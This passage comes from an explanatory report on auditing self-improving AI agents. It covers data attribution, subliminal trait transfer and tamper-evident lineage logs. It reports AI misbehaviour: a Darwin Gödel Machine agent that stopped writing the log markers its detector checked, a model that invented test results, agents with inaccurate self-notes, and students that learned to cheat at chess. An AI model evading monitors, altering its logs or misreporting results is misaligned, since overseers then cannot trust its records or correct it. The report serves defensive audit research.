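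### Influence functions

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. A model is trained on the examples with weight 1, and a test then measures a number, such as the model's loss on a certain text (a measure of how badly it predicts that text). That number is a function of the weights, f(w), and *MAGIC* treats attribution as the problem of predicting how f(w) would change if some of the weights dropped to 0.

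The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the example. For a model trained on a billion documents, that would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model. For a training example z and a test text z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each model parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. If the influence I is positive, removing z from the n training examples would make the model worse at predicting z′, raising the loss on z′ by about I/n.

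The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples, which hold some parameters in place more firmly than others. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient for z′ is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so without the Hessian they would have equal influence. But if the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, their influences are 0.1 and 10. Removing the first example would hardly change the first parameter, because the rest of the data holds it in place.

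*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works less well for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which estimates each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables.

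### TracIn and the lineage of checkpoints

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. When a model takes a training step on z with learning rate η (the size of the step), its parameters change by −η∇L(z). The loss on z′ therefore falls by about η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these effects over a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

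TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(θₖ, z) · ∇L(θₖ, z′)

where θₖ is the model at checkpoint k. A model with two parameters and two checkpoints might give these results:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient for z | Gradient for z′ | Product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | (1, −2) | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.05 |

The total is 0.25, so z helped the model learn z′. An auditor who had only the second checkpoint would get −0.05 and conclude that z had slightly hindered that learning. TracIn therefore needs a lineage record of its own, with the saved checkpoints in order and the learning rate at each. If developers delete the early checkpoints to save space, they lose the evidence of what the model learned early.

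### Datamodels, TRAK and a test against retraining

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's behaviour directly from its training set, usually by adding up a fixed contribution from each example:

f̂(w) = β₀ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₙwₙ

The straightforward way to find the contributions β is to train many models on random parts of the data and fit the function to the results. *TRAK* (2023) does this with less computation. It approximates the network by a linear model based on its gradients, compresses each gradient into a short random summary, and averages the results over several trained models or checkpoints.

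Researchers check all these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random subset of the training set, such as 1%, retrain the model and record how its output changes. After repeating this with many subsets, they rank the subsets by predicted and actual change, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, its score is 0.8. Random guessing scores about 0. Retraining plays the same role here as replay experiments do for an explorer's edits.

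The score has two weaknesses for an auditor. It compares only rankings, so a method can score 1 and still get the size of every effect wrong. It also tests the removal of random examples, while an auditor will usually want to know the effect of removing a particular group, such as all the documents on breaking into servers.

### How well do the methods work on language models?

Until recently, methods for tracing what a model learned back to its training data worked poorly. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues trained a language model on new facts and found that an ordinary keyword search was better than TracIn, one of these methods, at finding the sentences the model had learned them from.

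MAGIC was a large improvement. Ilyas and Engstrom calculate the exact gradient of the final model's output with respect to every example's weight. They work backwards through the whole training run, calculating how each example's weight affected that output through each step. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, points out that a naive version would have to save the model after every step. The actual algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the others, so it also needs a record of which examples the model was trained on at each step.

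When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image model, while the older methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) got similar scores of 0.91 on an image model and 0.995 on a language model with 92 million parameters.

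MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data, which is what an auditor investigating an incident wants to know. Older methods predict the average over many possible training runs. MAGIC's main drawback is that each question takes three to five times as much computing as training the model did. When Chen and colleagues tried to answer 500 questions with 50 backward passes instead of 500, the scores fell to 0.34 and 0.39. This may not matter much in an audit, which might have only one question. Chen and colleagues also show that one pass can handle any weighted sum of questions, so an auditor could combine the model's loss on 40 transcripts of successful attacks into a single number and attribute that number to the training data. But the measure has to change smoothly with the model's parameters, so an auditor can't use a plain pass or fail on the probe.

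The language-model results also cover only fine-tuning, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that MAGIC may have to leave out the first part of training. If a model learned about passwords during its original training on web text, the auditor would need several times the computing used for that training, which is not feasible for a leading model. The method requires the weights, the data and the training code. An outside auditor of the Darwin Gödel Machine has none of these for the Claude models that powered it, so only Anthropic could attempt such an analysis.

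Sindlinger and colleagues tested the influence functions that need less computation on language models they trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained a second model without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. If the full model had learned the property and the second had not, the removed sentences must have been responsible. The researchers then ranked the training sentences by how much more strongly each supported a correct test sentence than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten were among those removed.

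The results depended heavily on the property. For one construction, removed sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

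Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the ten most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris but not France. An auditor looking for documents that explain how to attack a server might likewise find general pages about networks that each taught the model a little.

Facts were also hard to remove. On a multiple-choice test, the model trained on all of Wikipedia correctly answered questions about roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, but the model trained on the remaining text still answered about 400 of the 660 correctly. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, and others may follow from related facts. Even so, a developer who deleted every document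 that obviously taught a dangerous capability might find that the retrained model still had it.

### Finding copied text

A model sometimes repeats its training data word for word, and then a text search is enough to find the source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that also appear in a model's output. The system starts at each word of the output and finds the longest exact match in the training data, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It then trims matches that break off in the middle of a word and drops those that lie inside longer ones.

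A verbatim match with the training data is quick and easy to check, but it doesn't show that the matching text influenced the output. A common phrase may match thousands of documents that had no effect on the answer. Verbatim matching also misses code with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those above 15, because renaming a variable breaks the match wherever the variable occurs. Coding agents often rename variables, so the lack of a match is very weak evidence that the capability didn't come from the training data.

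### Systems that generate their own training data

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves the language model unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite their training scripts and train new models. Such agents might produce much of their own training data, as systems already do in online reinforcement learning. In each round, the current model (the policy) acts, the program records its actions and how well they worked, and training on these records produces the next policy.

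This makes attribution circular, since the policy determines the data it is then trained on. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids the problem by analyzing one round at a time. Within a round, the records are fixed, so a version of TracIn can estimate which of them helped.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a record's effects through later rounds. In a simulated Moon landing, some records that seemed harmful in the short run turned out to be useful, because they helped to stabilize the lander. A record affects later policies in two ways. It changes the parameters from which later training starts, and it changes what later policies do and therefore which records they collect. If Δ is the change in the parameters caused by removing one record, each later training step updates it to

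Δ_new = AΔ_old + BΔ_start

where Δ_start is the change in the policy that collected the current round's data. The matrix A describes how a training step passes on an existing change, and B describes the effect of the different data.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots. Their method had datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out B made almost no difference, which is convenient because A is easier to interpret. But the test covered only two rounds, so changes in the data had little time to build up. Scores around 0.2 are also low, so an auditor shouldn't put much trust in the ranking of individual records.

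Even with a perfect ranking of records by influence, the auditor would still have to explain how the most influential record came about. Suppose that record, for an attack, comes from round 7, when policy 7 scanned a network and got a reward. The auditor then has to ask why policy 7 scanned the network, and the answer may be a record from round 4, which policy 4 produced. The auditor can stop on reaching something a policy did by chance, or the original model and its training data. Tracing the capability this way requires knowing which policy produced each record and having that policy's checkpoint.

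OpenAI has traced a harmless habit through a loop of this kind. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often with each generation. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal had accidentally favoured such metaphors in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, and a feedback loop in training spread them to other modes. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as in the other modes. Comparing modes was enough to point to the source, without estimating the influence of individual examples. However, goblin mentions are easy to count, and a dangerous capability may leave no such trace in ordinary conversations.

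### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods become much less useful if the responsible data look harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of their procedure. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune another model, the student, on these lists. The lists never mention cats, but the student sometimes develops a preference for them.

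Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models came from the same base model, and proved a theorem that helps to explain it. A simplified version goes as follows. Say that the base model has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that includes the trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd, where J describes how the output depends on the parameters. The student starts at θ₀, and a training step that brings its output closer to the teacher's changes its parameters by

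Δθ = ηJᵀJd

The dot product of this change with d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the prompt was about. If the student has a different base model, its J is different too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills can pass to a student in the same way as a fondness for cats. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, or to 59.8% when the researchers trained only certain layers of both models. A student trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions did not improve.

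Another experiment tested a skill that the student almost completely lacked, predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in these outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. When it learned from the text alone, it learned only the answer format. In a separate experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

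Dubiński and colleagues call these results an existence proof. The tasks are artificial, and none of the experiments transferred a skill as complicated as breaking into a server. The letter-counting result is still worrying, because training on plain text greatly improved a skill the student already partly had. Many dangerous capabilities would start out partly developed.

Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that AI judges failed to identify it in Cloud and colleagues' tests. A search for matching text would also fail, since there is nothing to match. Data attribution might do better because it uses gradients, and Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients of some subliminal data correlate with the teacher's bias, but only for teachers biased by adding a fixed vector to their internal activity.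 They also point out that someone who traced a behaviour to the right data still wouldn't understand the connection. An auditor would probably doubt a result that attributed an attack to a list of numbers, even if it were correct.

### Would recorded parentage catch it?

A record of which model produced each dataset would help here because it doesn't depend on what the data contain. If an auditor finds a dangerous capability in the teacher, they can use the record to find every model trained on the teacher's outputs and run the probe on those models, even if their training data look harmless. Comparing weights afterwards can't recover this link, so somebody has to record it at the time.

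Limiting the list to students with the same base model as the teacher could leave out others that acquired the capability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions earlier work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. However, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting to a student from a different family, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

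Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied subliminal learning with small models that differed in their random starting weights, training data, size or design. They counted how many student models preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group did.

| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among those students |
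|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

With number lists, transfer between different models was usually rare and weak, though the largest increase in the second row was 61 points. Transfer was more common in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. It therefore makes sense to test students that share the teacher's base model first, but still to test the others.

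On-policy distillation also leaves a gap in any log that names only the author of each document. Because the student wrote the text, the log would list the student as the source of its own training data and omit the teacher, even though the trait came from the teacher's probabilities. The record has to include every model that contributed to the training signal, just as an explorer's record has to include every program in the prompt.

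Such a record can also help to find a trait that nobody thought to test for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes in its weights. A hidden trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task. For example, three datasets might change the weights by 9, 1 and 5 in a direction related to coding, and by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of the trait. The average change is larger for coding, but dividing each average by the variance gives about 0.5 for coding and 50 for the trait. The researchers then exaggerate the change in the trait's direction and see what the model starts to talk about. In their tests, this revealed the animal preferences without the researchers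 having to specify what to look for.

The method works only if the auditor knows which datasets came from the same teacher. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, which is reasonable for a love of owls. But skill at breaking into servers overlaps with ordinary programming, so it would probably vary with the amount of code in each dataset, and the method could mistake it for one of the useful skills. The auditor would then have to test each student on the list directly for the capability.

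## Can the record be trusted if the explorer can alter it?

An auditor who relies on recorded parentage also relies on the program that recorded it. In a self-improving agent, the agent may be able to edit that program. The Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114, for instance, stopped writing the log markers that its detector checked for.

A reliable record has to be true when written, complete, and unchanged since. These properties can fail separately. Suppose the sandbox around the six-version explorer counts how often each version tries to open a forbidden network connection, and the log lists 7 attempts for D. If the counter missed half of D's attempts, the entry was false when written. If F also made attempts but has no entry, the log is incomplete. If someone later changes D's 7 to a 0, the log is no longer the one that was written. Cryptography is very good at exposing later changes, but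 much less useful for ensuring that a log is true and complete in the first place.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the hash before it:

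hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

A toy hash function shows the effect. It starts from 5, and for each entry it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The log below covers B and its descendants.

| Version | Forbidden attempts | Original hash | Hash if D's entry becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 155 | 155 |
| D | 7 | 812 | 805 |
| E | 12 | 184 | 967 |
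| F | 9 | 713 | 986 |

For D, 31 × 155 + 7 = 4,812, so the hash is 812. With a 0 instead of the 7, the hash is 805, and the hashes of E and F change too, although their own entries stay the same.

If the old hashes are still in the file, an auditor who recomputes them will find a mismatch at D. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the hashes, which makes the altered log consistent. The log will then end in 986 instead of 713, and only someone who already has the 713 can notice the change. A hash chain therefore protects a log only if a person or organisation that neither the explorer nor its operators control holds a copy of the latest hash.

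That copy covers only the entries made so far, so the developers have to keep sending new ones. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one for each of the 80 agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine run would take up only about 2.5 kB. Frequent copies also help locate a change. An auditor who holds only the 713 can tell that the log has changed, while one who also holds the 155 can tell that B's entry is intact. Neither can recover D's original 7 from a hash, so somebody also has to keep a backup.

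### Merkle trees

Checking an early entry in a hash chain means recomputing every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining the hashes in pairs. If h_B is now the hash of B's entry alone, and likewise for the others, the tree for the same log is

- h_BD = H(h_B, h_D)
- h_EF = H(h_E, h_F)
- root = H(h_BD, h_EF)

An auditor who holds the root can check D's entry with only that entry, h_B and h_EF. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with h_B and then with h_EF, and compares the outcome with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this check. For a log of the 1.1 billion agents saved from the largest Cerebras simulation, 31 hashes (about 1 kB) would be enough.

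As with a chain, someone other than the explorer has to hold the root. Both structures also preserve a false entry just as well as a true one.

### Who writes the entries?

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, sorts the links in a provenance record by how they arose. The software that runs the agent may have recorded a link directly, a person or model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it. The survey treats declared links as the weakest.

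The notes that self-improving agents keep for themselves can be wrong. In one experiment in *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper, and they kept notes on how earlier versions had done. One summary gives version 64's *reject* rate as 53%, while an entry in the memory file gives 53% as its *accept* rate. Other figures in the notes imply that the conference had accepted about half the papers. Version 64 predicted acceptance for 64% of those and 42% of the rest, or 53% overall, so the summary is wrong. The error is small, but agents used such notes to decide what to change next.

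Entries are more likely to be true if a separate process writes them. This process relays the agent's tool calls and model calls, records each one with its result, and saves the entries where the agent can't write. If the agent rewrites its own logging code, the main record is unaffected. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Auditable Agents* that checked each action before it ran and kept tamper-evident records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which would be about eight seconds over a thousand actions.

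The separate process can also sign each entry. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with a matching public key. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest of their four levels of protection, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones, because an outsider can check them without relying on the original system. However, a signature shows only which key signed an entry, so if the agent has the key, its false entries will also have valid signatures.

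A record kept by a separate process can still contain false statements. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's model invented test results, for example, the log accurately recorded what the model wrote. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, also warn that content from outside attackers can distort an agent's logs. The process should therefore store the tools' output separately from anything the agent or an outside source wrote about it.

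### Finding the gaps

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number every attempt before it starts. If the log contains attempts 1, 2 and 4, attempt 3 is missing. Something other than the explorer has to assign the numbers, because otherwise they would cover only the attempts the explorer counted. Numbering can't show that the last few entries are missing, so the auditor also needs an independent total. The researchers had set the Darwin Gödel Machine's run to 80 iterations, which gives the auditor that total. For model calls, the total may come from the provider's bill.

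A missing step can change the meaning of the steps around it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the check. Nian and colleagues suggest logging the start and end of each phase separately, so that an auditor can tell a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They regard this as an open problem.

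Numbering the entries doesn't help if they all lack the same field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it lists. A lineage record that leaves out the other programs in the prompt has the same problem.

### Rerunning a sample

An auditor can also test the truth of some entries by repeating the work they describe. Suppose a log has 80 test results, four of them false, and the auditor reruns 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one false result is

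1 − (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 69%

If only one result is false, the chance of catching it is 25%. A random sample therefore exposes widespread errors well but can easily miss isolated ones, so the auditor should also rerun every test on the line of descent under investigation. The developers should hand over the latest hash before they learn which entries the auditor has chosen.

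An auditor who reruns a false entry may not recognize it as false. If a recorded score of 40% on 60 tasks came out as 33% on the rerun, the difference could easily be noise. Edits are even harder to reproduce than scores, because a language model given the same prompt rarely writes the same program twice.

Some checks are exact, though. Applying the logged change to the parent's stored code should reproduce the child's code character for character, and a program can quickly check this for every entry. A match shows that the files are consistent, but it doesn't prove that the explorer started from that parent, because one can compute a change that turns any program into any other.

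### What can Hyperagents edit?

The more of its own code a system can change, the more of its record may come from code it has changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure selected the parents, maintained the archive and determined what to improve. Hyperagents combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes in a single program, all of which the agent can edit.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
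|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for solving tasks | editable | editable |
| The agent's own memory and logging | editable | editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | fixed | editable |
| Choice of parents | fixed | fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Evaluator and test tasks | probably fixed | fixed |
| Language model | fixed | fixed |
| Number of iterations | fixed | fixed |

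The "probably" is there because Zhang and colleagues, in the earlier paper's ethics statement, limit self-improvement to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", which could mean that the agents were free to edit the evaluation code too.

Hyperagents wrote their own performance trackers and memory tools without being told to. Their notes are useful evidence of why a version proposed a change. But in the memory tool printed in the paper, saving a note under an existing name replaces the old one, so the memory isn't even append-only.

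Zhang and colleagues also logged and released all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and test results. An auditor should prefer these logs to the agents' notes, after confirming that the agents could not edit the program that wrote them.

In the side experiment, the newest agent's code chose the next parents. The agents started by choosing parents at random, and in all five runs they soon switched to rules that favoured high scorers and gave a bonus to agents with few children. This didn't significantly improve the results, but it would complicate an audit. In the main experiments, an auditor can calculate any agent's chance of becoming a parent from one formula. When agents can edit the formula, it may change at every iteration, so the log has to include the selection code used each time. That code may come from an agent on another branch, and that agent then influences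 the search without being an ancestor of the new version.

Zhang and colleagues want future systems to change more of themselves, including the evaluation, the execution environment and eventually the hardware. An auditor could still follow such a system if it could not alter the logging process or its storage. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which would also be a natural place for the logging process.

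### What do current systems do?

Few systems seem to protect their records in these ways. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues cover 71 works, and the published descriptions of the tracing systems they compare don't mention tamper-evidence, signatures or attestation (technical proof of which software produced a record). They write that such a trace is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting papers, so they may have missed some better-protected systems. But Nian and colleagues also found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

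*Always-On Agents* found mostly static logs, but it also describes several designs with signed histories or Merkle trees, so the techniques are well known. Nian and colleagues measured only a small delay in their test, which suggests that speed isn't the main obstacle either.

Some newer proposals include protected records. They concern skills, which are packages of instructions or code that an agent can load. Under the rules in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an agent can't change a loaded skill unless a person approves. A hash-chained log stores the skill's hash before and after the change, along with the person's decision. The log also records refused requests, which would be valuable to an auditor because archives often omit failed attempts. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes a framework that produces hash-chained receipts of what an agent did, when, and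 under which policy.

### Tested records of new skills

Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose a record of skill acquisition itself, which is close to what an auditor of a dangerous capability needs. Their design works as follows:

1. The agent attempts tasks while the system logs its tool calls, results and memory updates.
2. A separate program extracts a reusable skill from a successful attempt and specifies its inputs and expected output.
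3. A verifier replays the skill on new tasks, without relying on the agent's own account.
4. If the skill passes, it joins a graph that shows which skills can work together.
5. The system stores the evidence for this decision, including test results, hashes and the verifier's version, where the agent can't write to it.

So far, Huang and Huang have built a small demonstration. Its tasks have exact answers, its tools always return the same output for the same input, and each skill comes from a single tool call. The verifier replays each skill on similar tasks and saves a report with the pass rate, the times of the checks and a hash of the skill. Huang and Huang present a plan for a proper evaluation but no results, so it is unclear how well the design would handle a long and unpredictable skill such as breaking into a server.

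They acknowledge that replay takes extra computing and is harder when the environment changes between runs. A loosely specified skill can pass its tests and still fail in unusual cases. The design also depends on keeping the verifier and the stored evidence out of the agent's reach.

Another problem for a safety audit is that the verifier tests whether a skill works, not whether it is dangerous. B's session tool and D's retries could each enter the graph as a useful programming skill, with sound evidence and the right date, and the auditor would still need the probe.

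## Which records should be kept, and who may read them?

Once an audit identifies D as the version that introduced a dangerous capability, the developers need to withdraw D and everything that inherited the capability from it. They can do that only if they kept the right records. But the same records could help a thief rebuild the capability, so the developers also have to decide who may read them.

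### Recalling the descendants

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, points out that it is harder to prove that a recall has worked than that an attack has. One successful break-in shows that E can break into a server, but a recall has to reach every place from which the capability could come back into use. Most of the work the survey covers deals with earlier stages, such as what an agent may store or whether a control immediately blocks a harmful action. The survey found little evidence on repairing descendants, or on what happens once an agent starts changing itself again. *Always-On Agents* likewise calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored data.

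A careful recall could go as follows:

1. Pause the explorer, so that it can't produce more descendants during the search.
2. Copy the whole lineage record to a place the explorer can't write to.
3. Follow the links forwards from D, including links for copied code and for models trained on D's output.
4. Take every version on the resulting list out of use.
5. Run the probe on any version that people still need, and reinstate it only if it lacks the capability.
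6. Restart the explorer and keep running the probe on new versions.

The copying has to come before any deletion. Suppose the explorer had edited F into another version, G, whose entry names F as its parent. If the developers delete F and its entry before looking for F's children, G's entry will point to something that no longer exists, and nothing will connect G to D.

Reinstating versions is risky because a test can miss a capability. If 20 descendants all have it and each test has a 5% chance of missing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes back into use. Developers should therefore leave a descendant out of use unless somebody needs it.

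Even a careful recall can reach only the descendants the developers find. Suppose that before the audit, an engineer on another team copied F to a different server to fix bugs there, and nobody logged the copy. A new search then started from this copy, X, and edited it into Y.

| Version | Where it came from | Is the link on record? | Does the recall find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | edit of D | yes | yes |
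| F | edit of D | yes | yes |
| X | copy of F | no | no |
| Y | edit of X | yes, but only on the other server | no |

The developers withdraw D, E and F and believe they have finished. The other team's log has no gaps, but it begins with X, which looks like a fresh starting agent. If somebody later adds Y to the first archive as an example for new edits, the capability may return there with no apparent source.

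Searching the company's servers for files with F's hash would find X, because X is an exact copy of F. The other team's log would then lead to Y. If that team had already deleted X, the search would find nothing, because even a small edit gives Y a different hash.

Missing links do more damage in long lines of descent. If developers log each link with probability q, the chance of finding a version k links below D is

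q^k

If 95% of links are recorded, tracing descendants from D has a 74% chance of finding a version six links below it, assuming that each version has only one route back to D and that links are missing independently of one another.

Rolling the search back to B doesn't remove the danger either, because B is one edit away from the capability. If one in 50 edits to B produces it, 100 more edits have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. Sheth and colleagues describe the general problem as a failure of temporal safety certification, in which a system passes its safety assessment but later versions exceed the acceptable risk.

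Some consequences lie outside the archive. If E created an account on somebody's server, deleting E does not remove the account. *Always-On Agents* includes such effects in what an agent's records should cover, so that people can trace each one to the stored item that led to it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and California's SB 53 all contain duties concerning records or incidents, but none expressly requires developers to keep the intermediate versions from a search.

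| Rules | Do they cover development runs? | What must developers keep? | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Generally not, only systems on the market or in use | Logs for at least six months, technical documentation for ten years | 15 days, or less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Partly, through risk assessments during a model's development | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, plus incident records for at least five years | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
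| California's SB 53 | Partly, through risks from a company's internal use of its models | Unredacted versions of certain published documents for five years | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. A coding agent would not usually be one. The logs record events while the system is in use, and the Act exempts most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The technical documentation the Act requires comes closest to a lineage record, because it must describe how the current version relates to earlier ones and what changes the developer made. But a description is enough, so the developer may delete the earlier versions.

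These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so developers should check which date now applies.

After a serious incident, the Act requires the developer to investigate, but also to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would greatly help an auditor, and it is the same precaution as copying the lineage record before deleting anything.

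The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and document and report serious incidents. They can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, which would mean testing some intermediate versions but not storing them. Under the same chapter, access to new tools can also be a reason to update a model's risk report. However, someone who only evolves a harness around another company's model probably doesn't count as that model's developer.

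SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and regularly send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state. The duties could cover an explorer that such a company runs for its own research, but they would not apply to a start-up running the same explorer on a rented model.

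The duty to report incidents depends mostly on harm. If an auditor finds in a sandbox that E can break into a server, and E has never done so outside it, the finding alone would not normally be a serious incident under the AI Act. SB 53 includes some cases without injuries, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, but it would not usually cover a dangerous capability that nobody has used.

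### What outside evaluators can read

Outsiders now get access to companies' internal records mainly through voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was starting to get "employee-like access". According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), who quotes the announcement in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

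This agreement seems to extend to training histories. The pledge behind it, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. The quoted terms don't mention archives of self-modifying agents, but evaluators with the same tools as the company's risk assessors could presumably read any archive those assessors can.

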